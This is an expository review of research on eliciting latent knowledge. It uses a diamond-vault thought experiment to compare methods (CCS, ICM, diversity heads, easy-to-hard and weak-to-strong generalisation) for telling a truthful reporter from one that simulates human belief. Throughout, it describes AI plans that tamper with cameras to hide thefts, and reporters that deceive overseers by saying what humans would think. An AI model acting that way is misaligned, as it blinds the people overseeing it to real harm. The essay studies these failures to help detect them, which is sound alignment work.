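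Lee and colleagues also suggest choosing between heads without new labels, by looking at what each head relies on. They used Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions of an image that most affect a classifier's answer. On the images of digits and vehicles, it highlighted the digit for one head and the vehicle for the other. Anyone who knows that the task is about vehicles can then choose the second head after seeing one training image. Teney and colleagues likewise argue that the training data can't supply the information for this choice, and they list inspection by an expert among the ways to add it.

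An expert who inspected the reporters would look at activations instead of pictures. A reporter that depended only on the activations encoding the forecast video would be suspect. But a reporter that answers whether the thing on camera would pass for the diamond might read the same part of the predictor as the direct reporter does. To tell the two reporters apart, the expert would need to know what the activations represent, which is much of what the trainers wanted from a reporter.

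### Using every head

The trainers could keep all the heads instead of choosing one, and have the system abstain whenever the heads disagree. If the heads were the direct reporter and the human-simulating reporter, the system would abstain on exactly the 40 hidden thefts.

Some evidence suggests that heads trained to disagree are good at indicating uncertainty. Pagliardini and colleagues trained groups of four models on five of the ten classes in a standard image set, then showed them images from a different set. Ordinary groups often gave an answer more than 90% probability, although no answer could be right. Groups trained to disagree with D-BAT mostly stayed below 70%, and were about as accurate as the ordinary groups on familiar classes (91.2% against 92%). Rubinstein and colleagues found that the images their models disagreed on most were often ambiguous. One was a drawing of a cowboy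 hat, which some models classed as a comic book.

However, disagreement is useful only when it falls on the right clips. The human-simulating reporter and the head that outputs "safe" on 60% of every kind of clip agree on 112 clips. Both output "safe" on 96 of those, and 24 of the 96 are hidden thefts. The system would abstain on 88 clips, and a quarter of the clips it passed as safe would still be thefts.

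The trainers could instead approve a plan only if every head labels it safe. This rule kept exactly the 120 safe clips when the candidates were the two reporters. The trainers don't need to know which head is the direct reporter. As long as one of them is, and the predictor has correctly computed what happens, the rule rejects every plan that allows a theft, however bad the other heads are.

The other heads can still make the system useless by rejecting too many good plans. If a third head labels only 30 of the 120 safe clips "safe", the rule accepts those 30 plans and rejects 90 good ones along with the 80 thefts. Adding heads can never increase the number of accepted plans. If each extra head independently labels 60% of the safe clips "safe", the rule accepts 72 of the 120 good plans with one extra head, about 43 with two, and about 9 with five. If a D-BAT head labels every unfamiliar clip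 "stolen", the rule accepts none.

Christiano and colleagues warned against rewarding reporters for differing from one another. On clips where one head outputs "safe", such a reward lets another lower its loss by outputting "stolen", whether or not the predictor has inferred a theft.

The trainers could remove some of these heads by testing them on plans they know to be safe. A trusted operator might run complicated but harmless sequences of actions, and the trainers could discard any head that reports a theft. The direct reporter would pass this test, since "safe" is the true answer. The human-simulating reporter would pass too, but the rule can still work as long as the direct reporter is also there. A head that can distinguish the operator's clips from the stronger AI's would also pass, then keep raising false alarms on the AI's clips.

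If none of the heads were a direct reporter, the result would be worse than too many false alarms, and harder to notice. The vault's search would tend to find thefts that all the heads rate as safe. The trainers would see a forecast showing the diamond on its pedestal, with a safe rating from every head.

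## Do consistency checks pick out the truth?

A consistency check compares a reporter's answers with each other instead of with labels. True answers can't contradict each other, but false answers to many related questions often do. The trainers can notice a contradiction without knowing which answer is wrong, so they could run these checks even on the hard clips.

A mistaken person's beliefs can be consistent. Someone who watches footage of a hidden theft and notices nothing believes that the diamond is on its pedestal, that no thief has it and that the camera works. These beliefs fit together, and they fit the footage. In fact, a thief has the diamond and the camera shows a fake image, which is also consistent and fits the footage. The human-simulating reporter answers from the person's beliefs and the direct reporter answers from the facts, so checking consistency one clip at a time doesn't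 favour either.

### Comparing answers across clips

Christiano and colleagues therefore suggested comparing answers about different clips. Suppose two clips have nearly the same actions and footage, but the edge of a fake screen is visible in only one. The human-simulating reporter reports tampering only in that clip. The trainers might find it suspicious that such similar actions led to tampering only where a person could see it.

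The human-simulating reporter treats each clip separately, so it isn't designed to pass this kind of check. A reporter that was designed to pass would have to handle an enormous number of possible comparisons, especially if the trainers chose the clips at random. Answering honestly might then take the least computation.

The counterexample is a reporter that gives whatever answers look consistent under the checks humans can apply. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such answers always exist, because otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth. People who choose between several consistent stories seem to need something more, such as a preference for simple models that have worked before. Finding the answers might also take little computation, since the checks depend mostly on the human's model, which doesn't grow with the predictor. Christiano and colleagues call this argument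 "very far from watertight" and think that some consistency check might still make answering honestly much faster.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

A year later, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried a much simpler check on real language models in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They aimed to make empirical progress on eliciting knowledge from current models, and did not aim for a solution that works in the worst case. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), trains a probe without labels, using only the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values.

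The method first makes a contrast pair from each question by adding each of the two possible answers to the same text. "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researchers then run the model on both texts and record its activations at the last word or word fragment of each.

The most obvious difference between the two sets of activations is that one comes from texts ending in "Yes" and the other from texts ending in "No". CCS removes this difference by subtracting the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and likewise for "No". Suppose one activation is 5 units higher when a text ends in "Yes" and 1 unit higher when the text is true. Its values are 6 for a true "Yes", 5 for a false "Yes", 1 for a true "No" and 0 for a false "No". If half the texts in each set are true, the averages are 5.5 for "Yes" and 0.5 for "No". After subtraction,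 every true text has the value 0.5 and every false one has −0.5.

The probe then turns a weighted sum of the normalised activations into a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the text is true. If *p*<sup>+</sup> is this number for the "Yes" text and *p*<sup>−</sup> for the "No" text, the loss for one question is

(*p*<sup>+</sup> − (1 − *p*<sup>−</sup>))<sup>2</sup> + min(*p*<sup>+</sup>, *p*<sup>−</sup>)<sup>2</sup>

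The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalises the smaller probability to encourage confident answers. A probe that gives 0.5 to both a statement and its negation has a loss of 0.25, and one that gives 0.95 to both has a loss of 1.71.

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten data sets, with questions about, for example, the sentiment of a review, the topic of a text or the more likely ending of a story. The table gives average accuracy for five of the models. Burns and colleagues left out the sixth, T0, because its training had included nine of the ten data sets.

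| Method | Uses labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | no | 62.8% |
| Asking directly, adjusted to give each answer half the time | no | 67.2% |
| CCS | no | 71.2% |
| Logistic regression on the same activations | yes | 83.7% |

The accuracy of CCS also varied with prompt wording only about half as much as that of the adjusted direct answers. A probe trained on one task often worked on another, and sometimes a single contrast pair was enough to train a good one.

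To see whether CCS found something different from the model's own answers, the researchers put absurd statements before the questions, such as a claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. On UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, the accuracy of the adjusted direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Most of the other models answered about as well as before. Correct statements had a similar effect, so the added text may simply have confused UnifiedQA. Random absurdities also don't form a coherent set of false beliefs that a probe could have learned instead of the truth. The researchers did not test a model that deliberately lied.

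### A hidden theft under the loss

Now suppose the trainers use CCS in the vault, with "The diamond is safe" and "The diamond is not safe" as the contrast pair. On a hidden theft, a probe that works as a direct reporter might give 0.05 to the first statement and 0.95 to the second. Its loss is

(0.05 − (1 − 0.95))<sup>2</sup> + 0.05<sup>2</sup> = 0.0025

A probe that works as a human-simulating reporter might give 0.95 and 0.05. The loss is then

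(0.95 − (1 − 0.05))<sup>2</sup> + 0.05<sup>2</sup> = 0.0025

The two probes agree on all the other clips, so they have the same total loss. The loss measures only confidence and consistency, and both probes give confident, consistent answers.

A probe that answers every question wrongly has the same loss as one that is always right, so CCS separates statements into two groups without determining which group is true. To decide, Burns and colleagues used the test labels and took whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy. They also describe a method that needs no labels: if two statements are in different groups, one is true and one is false, so the claim that both are true must be false, and the group containing that claim is the false one. In the vault, an easy clip would show which group is true. But neither method helps with the hidden thefts, because the human-simulating reporter's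 answers are not reversed. It gives the right answer on every easy clip and handles "and" correctly.

### Any feature will do

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this problem extends beyond beliefs. Their first theorem shows that for any rule *h* that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, a probe with *p*<sup>+</sup> = *h* and *p*<sup>−</sup> = 1 − *h* has a CCS loss of zero. The first term is zero because *h* − (1 − (1 − *h*)) = 0, and the second is zero because the smaller of *h* and 1 − *h* is always 0. The rule could be whether the diamond is safe, whether a person would think so, or whether the clip has an even number.

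Their second theorem covers probes that don't satisfy the loss perfectly. Replacing both probabilities with one minus their value changes such a probe's answer to a question. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The first term of the loss stays at 0.01. The second would fall from 0.04 to 0.01 because the original loss unintentionally favors low probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues correct this by using the smallest of *p*<sup>+</sup>, *p*<sup>−</sup>, 1 − *p*<sup>+</sup> and 1 − *p*<sup>−</sup>. The loss is then 0.02 both before and after the change. Since each answer can be changed separately, for any probe and any pattern of answers, some probe gives those answers with the same corrected loss.

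The theorems don't imply that training would find these probes. A linear probe can only use properties that the model's activations encode linearly, and most arbitrary patterns won't be encoded that way. As with the penalties and the diversity methods, which probe training finds depends on inductive bias. Farquhar and colleagues proposed that CCS finds the most salient feature, meaning one that the model represents strongly, whether or not it is related to truth.

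### Bananas, sheds and Alice

To test this, the researchers added irrelevant features to the data. In the first experiment, Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, read positive and negative film reviews. They added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. CCS and two standard methods for finding structure in unlabelled data had all classified the reviews well without these words, but adding them reduced accuracy to 50%, the level of chance. The two standard methods now separated the prompts by the added word, as did many of the 50 CCS probes, some of them perfectly.

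No real data set would contain such a feature, so the next experiment used an opinion instead. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and said whether she thought the review was positive or negative, which the researchers had chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion but did poorly at predicting whether the review was actually positive or negative. With a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was this clear only when her opinion appeared several times.

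In a third experiment, the prompt never stated Alice's opinion on the text to be classified. Its examples showed her classifying texts by topic and always answering wrongly when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given, though they were mostly right on other topics. The two standard methods usually gave the correct topic, so Alice's implied answer was a weaker rival to the truth than her stated opinion had been.

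Logistic regression trained with labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the activations still contained the correct answers, but nothing in the unlabelled methods favoured them. The third experiment is closest to the vault, because Alice is right on most topics and wrong in one identifiable kind of case. But the results don't prove that the probes had found a model of Alice's mind. Farquhar and colleagues point out that in the second experiment, for instance, a probe could get the same result by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end matched the one in Alice's opinion.

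Other evidence suggests that consistency contributed little to CCS's accuracy even when CCS succeeded. Principal component analysis, a standard method, finds the direction in which the differences between paired activations vary most. It doesn't use the laws of probability, yet in the tests by Burns and colleagues it was 70.1% accurate, close to CCS's 71.2%. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods also agreed on individual questions more often than two unrelated methods with the same accuracy would. Both methods use contrast pairs, so the pairs may have been more important than CCS's loss.

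### Which constraints would a human simulation break?

One reply is that negation is a very weak constraint, and that adding more constraints might help. Probabilities should also obey rules for "and" and "or", and beliefs about diamonds should be consistent with beliefs about doors and thieves. Such rules would eliminate arbitrary features like the random words "banana" and "shed". But Farquhar and colleagues expect that the rules would not eliminate other people's beliefs, because those beliefs mostly satisfy them too.

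In the Bayes-net version of the vault, the human-simulating reporter passes every consistency check, because the human's probabilities for a clip come from a single joint distribution and so obey the laws of probability. An exact simulation of a real person would sometimes contradict itself. But training against contradictions could produce a reporter that simulates someone who makes no logical mistakes and still can't see the theft. The predictor may not be perfectly coherent either, in which case strict checks would also penalise the direct reporter.

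Comparisons across clips are more promising. Christiano and colleagues give an example in which a robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops the theft. The vault normally has a 1% chance of stopping it and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that nothing seems to have happened. Some plans have a feature that looks harmless, such as repeatedly reading one memory location, but helps corrupt the camera. For these plans, the predictor assigns a 49% chance to tampering, while a human would still assign 1%.

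The forecast then shows a diamond for about half of these plans. A human who sees one has two equally likely explanations, successful defence and tampering, and needs only one of them. Over many such plans, the reporters would give these answers:

| | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reporter | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Human-simulating reporter | 25% | 25% | under 1% | 6% |

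The human-simulating reporter's answers almost never combine tampering with a safe diamond, although neither should prevent the other. The trainers could penalise this pattern without knowing what happened in any clip. However, the pattern appears only because the human misjudges how often the footage will show a diamond. If the human predicted the footage correctly on average, the reporter's answers would average to the human's original beliefs, in which the two events are independent.

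A bad reporter could also remove the pattern by reporting both events together more often. To adjust its answers in the right direction, it has to determine whether the human expects too many diamonds on camera or too few. Running the whole predictor many times to do this would take a lot of compute, but a slightly better model than the human's might be enough. Suppose this model is twice the size of the human's, the predictor is 10<sup>12</sup> times the size of the human's, and the compute for a run is proportional to model size. A thousand runs of the better model would then take about two billionths as much compute as one run of the predictor.

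Christiano and colleagues were more excited about examining why a reporter is consistent. For example, a diamond that is in the room after 10 minutes will probably still be there after 11. The direct reporter's answers might fit this expectation because the predictor has a neuron for each of these facts and a strong connection between the two. The human-simulating reporter's answers fit it because that reporter searches for explanations that a person would find consistent. To tell these reasons apart, the researchers would need a definition of a "reason" and a way to find one inside a network. They had neither, and described the approach as "pretty vague".

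Collin Burns suggested that only a few features would satisfy the consistency conditions, so people could list them and identify the model's own knowledge. But Farquhar and colleagues think the list would be long, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe.

### Internal coherence maximisation

A stronger form of coherence requires a whole set of answers to follow one recognisable rule. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) presents a method based on this idea, called internal coherence maximisation (ICM). It searches for a set of labels that a pretrained language model (one trained only to predict text) can easily predict from one another, then trains the model on them.

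Let *x<sub>i</sub>* be an example, such as a question with a proposed answer, and *y<sub>i</sub>* its label, "true" or "false". The score of a set of labels is

α × Σ<sub>*i*</sub> log *P*(*y<sub>i</sub>* | *x<sub>i</sub>*, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictory pairs

The first part is mutual predictability. For each example, the researchers put the other labelled examples into the model's prompt and measure the probability it gives to that example's label. Giving every example the same label would also make the labels predictable, so the second part subtracts a penalty for contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same sum as true. The weight α sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions.

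Trying every set of labels is impossible, so ICM searches step by step. It starts with about eight randomly labelled examples. It then picks another example, gives it the label that the model considers most probable given the rest, and resolves any contradictions this creates by trying the consistent alternatives. ICM keeps any change that raises the score, and keeps a change that lowers it by *d* with probability e<sup>−*d*/*T*</sup>, where the "temperature" *T* decreases during the search. For example, it keeps a change that lowers the score by 1 37% of the time at a temperature of 1, but only 14% of the time at 0.5. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape poor sets of labels. ICM can also return to an example and relabel it.

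The results were good enough that the researchers at first suspected a mistake. They repeated the search on a copy of the data with the labels removed, and one of them reproduced the findings with separate code. With Llama 3 models, ICM matched training on correct labels for judging solutions to school mathematics problems and for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. On Alpaca, which involves choosing the more helpful and harmless of two responses, it beat training on labels from ordinary human annotators. At identifying which of two blog posts a man had written, ICM and training on correct labels both reached about 80% accuracy, while five human annotators averaged 60%.

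Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic. They used the method to label 5,000 pairs of responses, then used these labels to train a reward model, which scores responses during further training. The assistant did about as well overall as one trained with human labels, but scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding.

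ICM did no better than chance on a task that the researchers designed to make it fail. They decided that the better of two poems was always the one containing the word "sun", but didn't tell the model. ICM failed because it finds rules that the model already associates with the task, and the model doesn't associate the word "sun" with better poems.

### Coherence and the choice of reporter

Mutual predictability improves on the CCS loss because it distinguishes a rule from an arbitrary pattern. Suppose a language model labels the 200 hard clips in the vault from written descriptions. If the labels are random, the model can predict each one from the others with a probability of only 0.5, so the mutual predictability is 200 × ln 0.5, or about −139. If the labels show whether the diamond is really safe and the model can predict each with probability 0.95, the mutual predictability is about −10.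 Nearly all the 2<sup>40</sup> patterns of answers to the hidden thefts would score worse than that.

But labels for whether a person would think the diamond is safe also follow a rule. If the model predicts each of these labels with probability 0.97, they get the highest score, about −6. The second part of the score doesn't penalise them because they contain no contradictions. The outcome depends on which rule the model can follow more easily, and for a model trained on human writing, that might well be the rule based on what people believe.

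Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, give a theory of such methods that supports this reading. They define coherence as the log of the joint probability that a model gives to a full set of answers, which is the probability of the first answer times that of the second given the first, and so on. ICM optimises a close variant, in which the probability of each answer is conditioned on all the others. Qiu and colleagues prove that choosing coherent answers amounts to preferring answers that the model can describe briefly. Among methods with this preference, the best guarantee on worst-case accuracy comes from using the model whose probabilities are closest to the process that generates the correct answers.

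According to Qiu and colleagues, a method without labels can improve accuracy because the supervision comes from what the model already learned in pretraining. Searching for coherent labels takes a preference the model already has and applies it consistently across many questions. If pretraining has led the model to give more probability to what humans would believe about a hidden theft than to the truth, a more thorough search will find the wrong labels more reliably.

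Bootstrapped few-shot prompting, a method from 2026, depends on the same preference. The model labels some examples, and the researchers put these labels into prompts for labelling new ones. They repeat this several times and use the last set of labels in the final prompt, without searching for the highest-scoring set. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by Shrivastava and colleagues in which the labels were about as accurate as those from ICM and took much less compute to produce. Qiu and colleagues argue that simple bootstrapping of this kind approximately optimises coherence.

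### Did the tests contain a coherent rival?

ICM's successes would be more reassuring if the data had contained a strong and coherent rival to the truth. TruthfulQA comes closest to having one by design, since a model that labelled answers by popular belief would get many wrong. ICM avoided that mistake with the larger Llama model, though it did somewhat worse than correct labels with the smaller one. But well-informed people know these beliefs are misconceptions, so a model that simulated such a person would also do well.

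The annotators couldn't reliably judge the blog posts. Their guesses never contradicted each other, so they would have passed ICM's check for contradictions, yet ICM found more accurate labels. This is evidence that ICM can be more accurate than human judgement when the model strongly represents the right answer. It isn't known whether the model represented the annotators' guesses strongly enough for them to be a real alternative.

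On Alpaca, the researchers treated the majority opinion of four people as the correct answer, so a perfect simulation of human judgement would have scored well. Such a simulation could also have scored well in the assistant's evaluation, which used another of Anthropic's reward models. The mathematics problems had objectively correct answers, but no second rule that competed with correctness.

Canavan and colleagues object that the data sets used to test these methods often contain no feature more salient than truth. When they added such features, none of the methods they tried worked reliably.

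## What does success from easy to hard questions show?

Unlike consistency checks, the simplest proposal for the vault uses labels. The trainers teach the reporter on labelled easy clips and hope that it will also be right about the hard ones. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalisation, and language models have often done well at it. Most of the evidence dates from 2023 and 2024 and comes from models far weaker than today's, so the comparisons matter more than the accuracies.

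### From school science to college science

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, compared three ways of preparing a language model for hard questions: with labelled easy questions, with labelled hard questions, or with no labels at all. Their main score, the supervision gap recovered, is

(easy − none) / (hard − none)

where each term is the accuracy on hard questions after that preparation. If the three accuracies are 58%, 60% and 50%, easy labels recover 0.8 of the gap.

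The paper measured difficulty in seven ways: school grade, an expert's rating, the kind of thinking required, question length, answer length, the number of reasoning steps, and how hard the question was for smaller models. These measures agreed only weakly with each other, but accuracy generally fell as each one rose. The table gives results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, prompted with eight or ten labelled examples.

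| Questions | Measure of difficulty | Gap recovered | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science | grade | 96% | ±10 points |
| School science | expert rating | 98% | ±36 points |
| School science | kind of thinking | 100% | ±20 points |
| High-school and college science | level | 97% | ±59 points |
| General-knowledge trivia | reasoning steps | 72% | ±93 points |
| School mathematics | reasoning steps | 79% | ±60 points |

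Only the first result is precise. For trivia, the interval runs from −21% to 165%. The score's denominator is a gap in accuracy that is often only a few points, so small errors in the accuracies change the score a lot. When the researchers tested on questions of all difficulties, the estimates were between 87% and 100%, with narrower intervals.

Recovery fell when the jump in difficulty was larger. On college science, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples recovered 57%. Easy examples could still be the better choice if their labels were more reliable. In one test, they worked better than hard examples once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong.

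Ten third-grade questions can't teach a model college physics, so the model must have learned the physics earlier. Hase and colleagues suggest that the examples may lead it to answer from an internal representation of truth that works at every level of difficulty. To check whether the examples only show the format of an answer, they tried trivially simple questions in the same format. Accuracy still depended on the examples' difficulty, so format wasn't the whole explanation. But a representation of what an educated person would answer could also work at every level of difficulty.

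### Evaluators trained on easy mathematics

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) started from the idea that judging a solution is easier than producing one. They used MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems in five levels of difficulty. Levels 1 to 3 came with solutions, while levels 4 and 5 came only as questions. On the easy levels, they trained a generator, which writes solutions, and an evaluator, which scores them. Their best evaluators judged both the separate steps of a solution and its final answer.

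The evaluator can then help on hard problems in two ways. One is weighted voting, in which the generator writes many solutions, the evaluator scores each one, and the final answer with the highest total score wins. With 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 52.5% of a 500-problem test set covering all five difficulty levels. Generators of that size trained on easy problems had reached at most 46.0% with simple majority voting over 256 solutions. Weighted voting had a larger advantage on the harder problems.

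The second way is reinforcement learning, in which the generator practises on problems and the evaluator's scores serve as rewards. A model with 7 billion parameters reached 34.0% after this training, compared with 33.0% for the best earlier system, which had used labels from all five levels. However, most of the improvement was on easy problems:

| Training data | Stage | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 |
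|---|---|---|---|
| First set of solutions | before reinforcement learning | 28.2% | 12.2% |
| | after | 45.4% | 14.9% |
| Second set of solutions | before reinforcement learning | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| | after | 53.8% | 16.0% |

The percentages imply that the test set has about 262 hard problems, so the gains at levels 4 and 5 are about seven problems in the first case and three in the second.

Sun and colleagues found a similar benefit from re-ranking in programming. An evaluator trained on introductory exercises chose the best of 16 programs written by a 34-billion-parameter model. On interview-level problems, 10.7% of the chosen programs passed every test, compared with 3.3% when the model wrote only one program.

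### Strong students and weak supervisors

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a different problem, in which the labels cover hard questions too but are sometimes wrong. (Collin Burns had also led the work on CCS.) The researchers, at the AI company OpenAI, let a small model play the part of the human supervisor. They trained it on correct labels, used its predictions on new examples as labels, and trained a much larger model, the student, on those. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels to estimate the best it could do, which they called the ceiling. The performance gap recovered is

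(student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 80%, the student's score is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75. A student that matched its supervisor would score 0, and one that reached the ceiling would score 1.

The students almost always did better than their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% of the gap when the two models were close in size, but almost none of it with the smallest supervisors. Students usually recovered about 10% when predicting which of two ChatGPT responses people would prefer.

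A high score doesn't necessarily mean the weak labels helped. If the strong model in the example had scored 77% with no labels, training on the weak labels would have made it worse, yet the gap recovered would still be 0.75. Similarly, in chess, students with very weak supervisors sometimes did worse than the same model without the training. Hase and colleagues avoid the problem by using the strong model without labels as their baseline.

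### When students copy mistakes

The student can do what the trainers want or learn to predict the supervisor's answers. Burns and colleagues explicitly connect the second possibility to the human simulator. Unlike the vault's trainers, they knew the right answers, so they could measure how often students repeated their supervisors' mistakes.

The performance gap recovered doesn't show this. Suppose the example above has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and the supervisor gets 400 wrong. A student that scores 75% might keep all 600 right answers, correct 150 of the mistakes and repeat the other 250. Or it might lose 50 of the right answers and correct 200 of the mistakes. It agrees with its supervisor on 850 questions in the first case and 750 in the second.

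In the experiments, students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some mistakes. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the supervisor's errors, even during its first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. But finding that moment requires correct labels, which the trainers don't have for hard questions.

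To discourage copying, the researchers added a confidence loss, which rewards the student for trusting its own answers:

loss = (1 − α) × *CE*(student, weak label) + α × *CE*(student, student's own rounded answer)

*CE* is cross-entropy, which is large when the student gives little probability to the target. Rounding turns the student's probability into a yes or no. The student therefore trains towards a mixture of the supervisor's probability and its own rounded answer. Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 20% probability of being true, while the student gives it 80%, which rounds to 100%. With α = 0.75, the value used for the largest students, the mixed target is 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 100% = 80%. This matches the student's existing answer, so the student can keep it, whereas ordinary training would push it towards 20%.

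For the largest student and smallest supervisor, the confidence loss raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. It helped less, or did harm, when the models were close in size. But the loss strengthens whatever answer the student already favours, so if a reporter initially favours what a person would believe about a hidden theft, the loss will make it give that answer more confidently.

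Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, but Burns and colleagues warn against concluding that the problem disappears with scale. Pretraining had not taught their students to imitate small language models, whereas training on human writing gives models a lot of practice at predicting what people will say.

An extreme test added the supervisor's verdict to every question as if it were a user's opinion, so that copying took no effort. Average recovery fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, or from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. Another experiment compared supervisors with equal accuracy but different kinds of mistakes. Students gained little when they could reproduce the mistakes exactly, but did much better than their supervisors when the mistakes were random.

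These experiments resemble the vault with the ten mislabelled glass copies, because the training labels reward copying. They provide less evidence about the case where all the labels are correct and both reporters fit them equally well.

### Newer results

Theory supports the warning about copying. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's errors and concludes that the supervisor must be accurate and well calibrated, and that the student must not train too long on the supervisor's labels. The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions and for tasks with numerical outputs, a student outperforms its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. A student that simulates its supervisor perfectly never disagrees with it, so its guaranteed improvement is zero.

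Canavan and colleagues cite two findings from 2025 about unreliable human supervision. Training on people's mistaken labels can make a model less accurate. Reinforcement learning from human feedback can make a model's answers more convincing to people but no more accurate. We would expect the second result if training favoured something like the human-simulating reporter.

In one of their own experiments, training on easy questions worked well with a large model. They trained a probe only on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to rank sequences of computer commands as safe or malicious. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter version. An unsupervised probe on the smaller model had reached 0.75 when its training data contained equal numbers of safe and malicious sequences.

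The first probe was useful far beyond arithmetic, whatever it was detecting. But a security expert would also recognise most malicious commands, so a probe that detects what an expert would say could rank them just as well.

### Both reporters pass the exam

Most benchmarks share this weakness. A competent physicist would give the correct answer to a college physics question, so a reporter that simulates the physicist scores the same as one that reports the model's latent knowledge.

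Success on college questions is evidence against simulators of people who know little. If labels on third-grade questions had produced a simulation of a typical third-grader, it would have failed the college questions. But a careful pupil and a professor answer third-grade questions the same way, so the labels fit a simulation of either one. The college results are therefore hardly any evidence against simulators of experts. In the vault, a simulated expert would still miss the thefts that no expert understands.

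Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 hard questions and the model knows the answers to 800. A competent person would get 20 of those 800 wrong.

| Hard questions | Number | Direct reporter | Human-simulating reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model knows, person would be right | 780 | right | right |
| Model knows, person would be wrong | 20 | right | wrong |
| Model doesn't know | 200 | wrong | wrong |
| Accuracy | 1,000 | 80% | 78% |

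The reporters differ on 2% of the questions, so the only evidence about which one training produced is a 2-point gap in accuracy. On 1,000 questions, the standard error of an accuracy near 80% is about 1.3 points. Even if an experimenter knew that the direct reporter would average exactly 80% on such questions and the other exactly 78%, a score of 80% would be only about three times as probable for the direct reporter as for the other. In practice nobody knows these averages in advance, and a direct reporter that was slightly worse at translating could also score 78%.

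The "supervision gap recovered" measure has the same problem. Suppose the model scores 70% without labels and 80% after training on hard questions. A direct reporter that scores 80% recovers 100% of the gap, and a human-simulating reporter that scores 78% recovers 80%. Both figures lie in the 70% to 100% range that Hase and colleagues report. Training on hard questions might also produce a human-simulating reporter. The models trained on easy and hard questions would then both score 78%, and easy labels would seem to recover the whole gap, just as they would with a direct reporter.

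Mistakes in the answer key can even change which reporter scores higher, as with the ten glass copies. If the key contained the expected human mistake on all 20 disputed questions, the direct reporter would score 78% and the human-simulating reporter 80%.

### Hard for the model or hard to check

In these studies, "hard" means two different things. A competition problem may be too difficult for a model to solve, although anyone with the answer key can check the result. With a hidden theft, the predictor has already worked out what happened, but the trainers can't check it.

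| | Trainers can check | Trainers can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Model knows | a school arithmetic problem | a hidden theft |
| Model doesn't know | a competition problem beyond its ability | an unsolved scientific question |

Eliciting latent knowledge concerns the top right cell. Most tests of easy-to-hard generalisation move down the left column, from questions the model can easily answer to questions it often can't. A model may fail there only because it lacks the ability. When Burns and colleagues trained models on correctly labelled easy chess puzzles, the models improved on average but did no better on the hardest puzzles than without that training. That result doesn't show whether the models had learned to find the best move or to predict a weaker player's move.

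The right-hand column raises another difficulty, because trainers who can't check an answer also need to know whether the model has one. Canavan and colleagues tested this by mixing solutions to school mathematics problems with political value judgements, which have no agreed truth value. A good method should give confident scores to the mathematics and intermediate scores to the value judgements. They measured what share of the overall spread in scores came from the mathematics. A share of 50% would mean that a method was equally confident about both. Every method that used no labels, or only labels for easy questions, stayed below 60%, although some were good at separating correct from incorrect solutions. A confident answer from such a method therefore isn't good evidence that the model knows the answer.

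### What a discriminating test needs

To tell the two reporters apart, an experimenter needs hard questions on which the truth differs from the answer a person with the trainers' evidence would give. The experimenter has to know the truth but keep it out of the training labels. The model must also contain this information, since otherwise a direct reporter would fail as well. The experimenter can check this by training a separate probe on correct labels for similar questions. If that probe fails too, the test can't show whether the reporter failed to report information in the model or the model lacked that information.

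The experimenter should then score the disputed questions separately. In the example, the direct reporter gets all 20 disputed questions right and the human-simulating reporter gets none. Their accuracy differs by 100 percentage points on these questions, compared with 2 points overall.

Weak-to-strong experiments come close to meeting these conditions, because the researchers know exactly where the supervisor is wrong. But they usually lack a supervisor that the student model would imitate as readily as it would a human.

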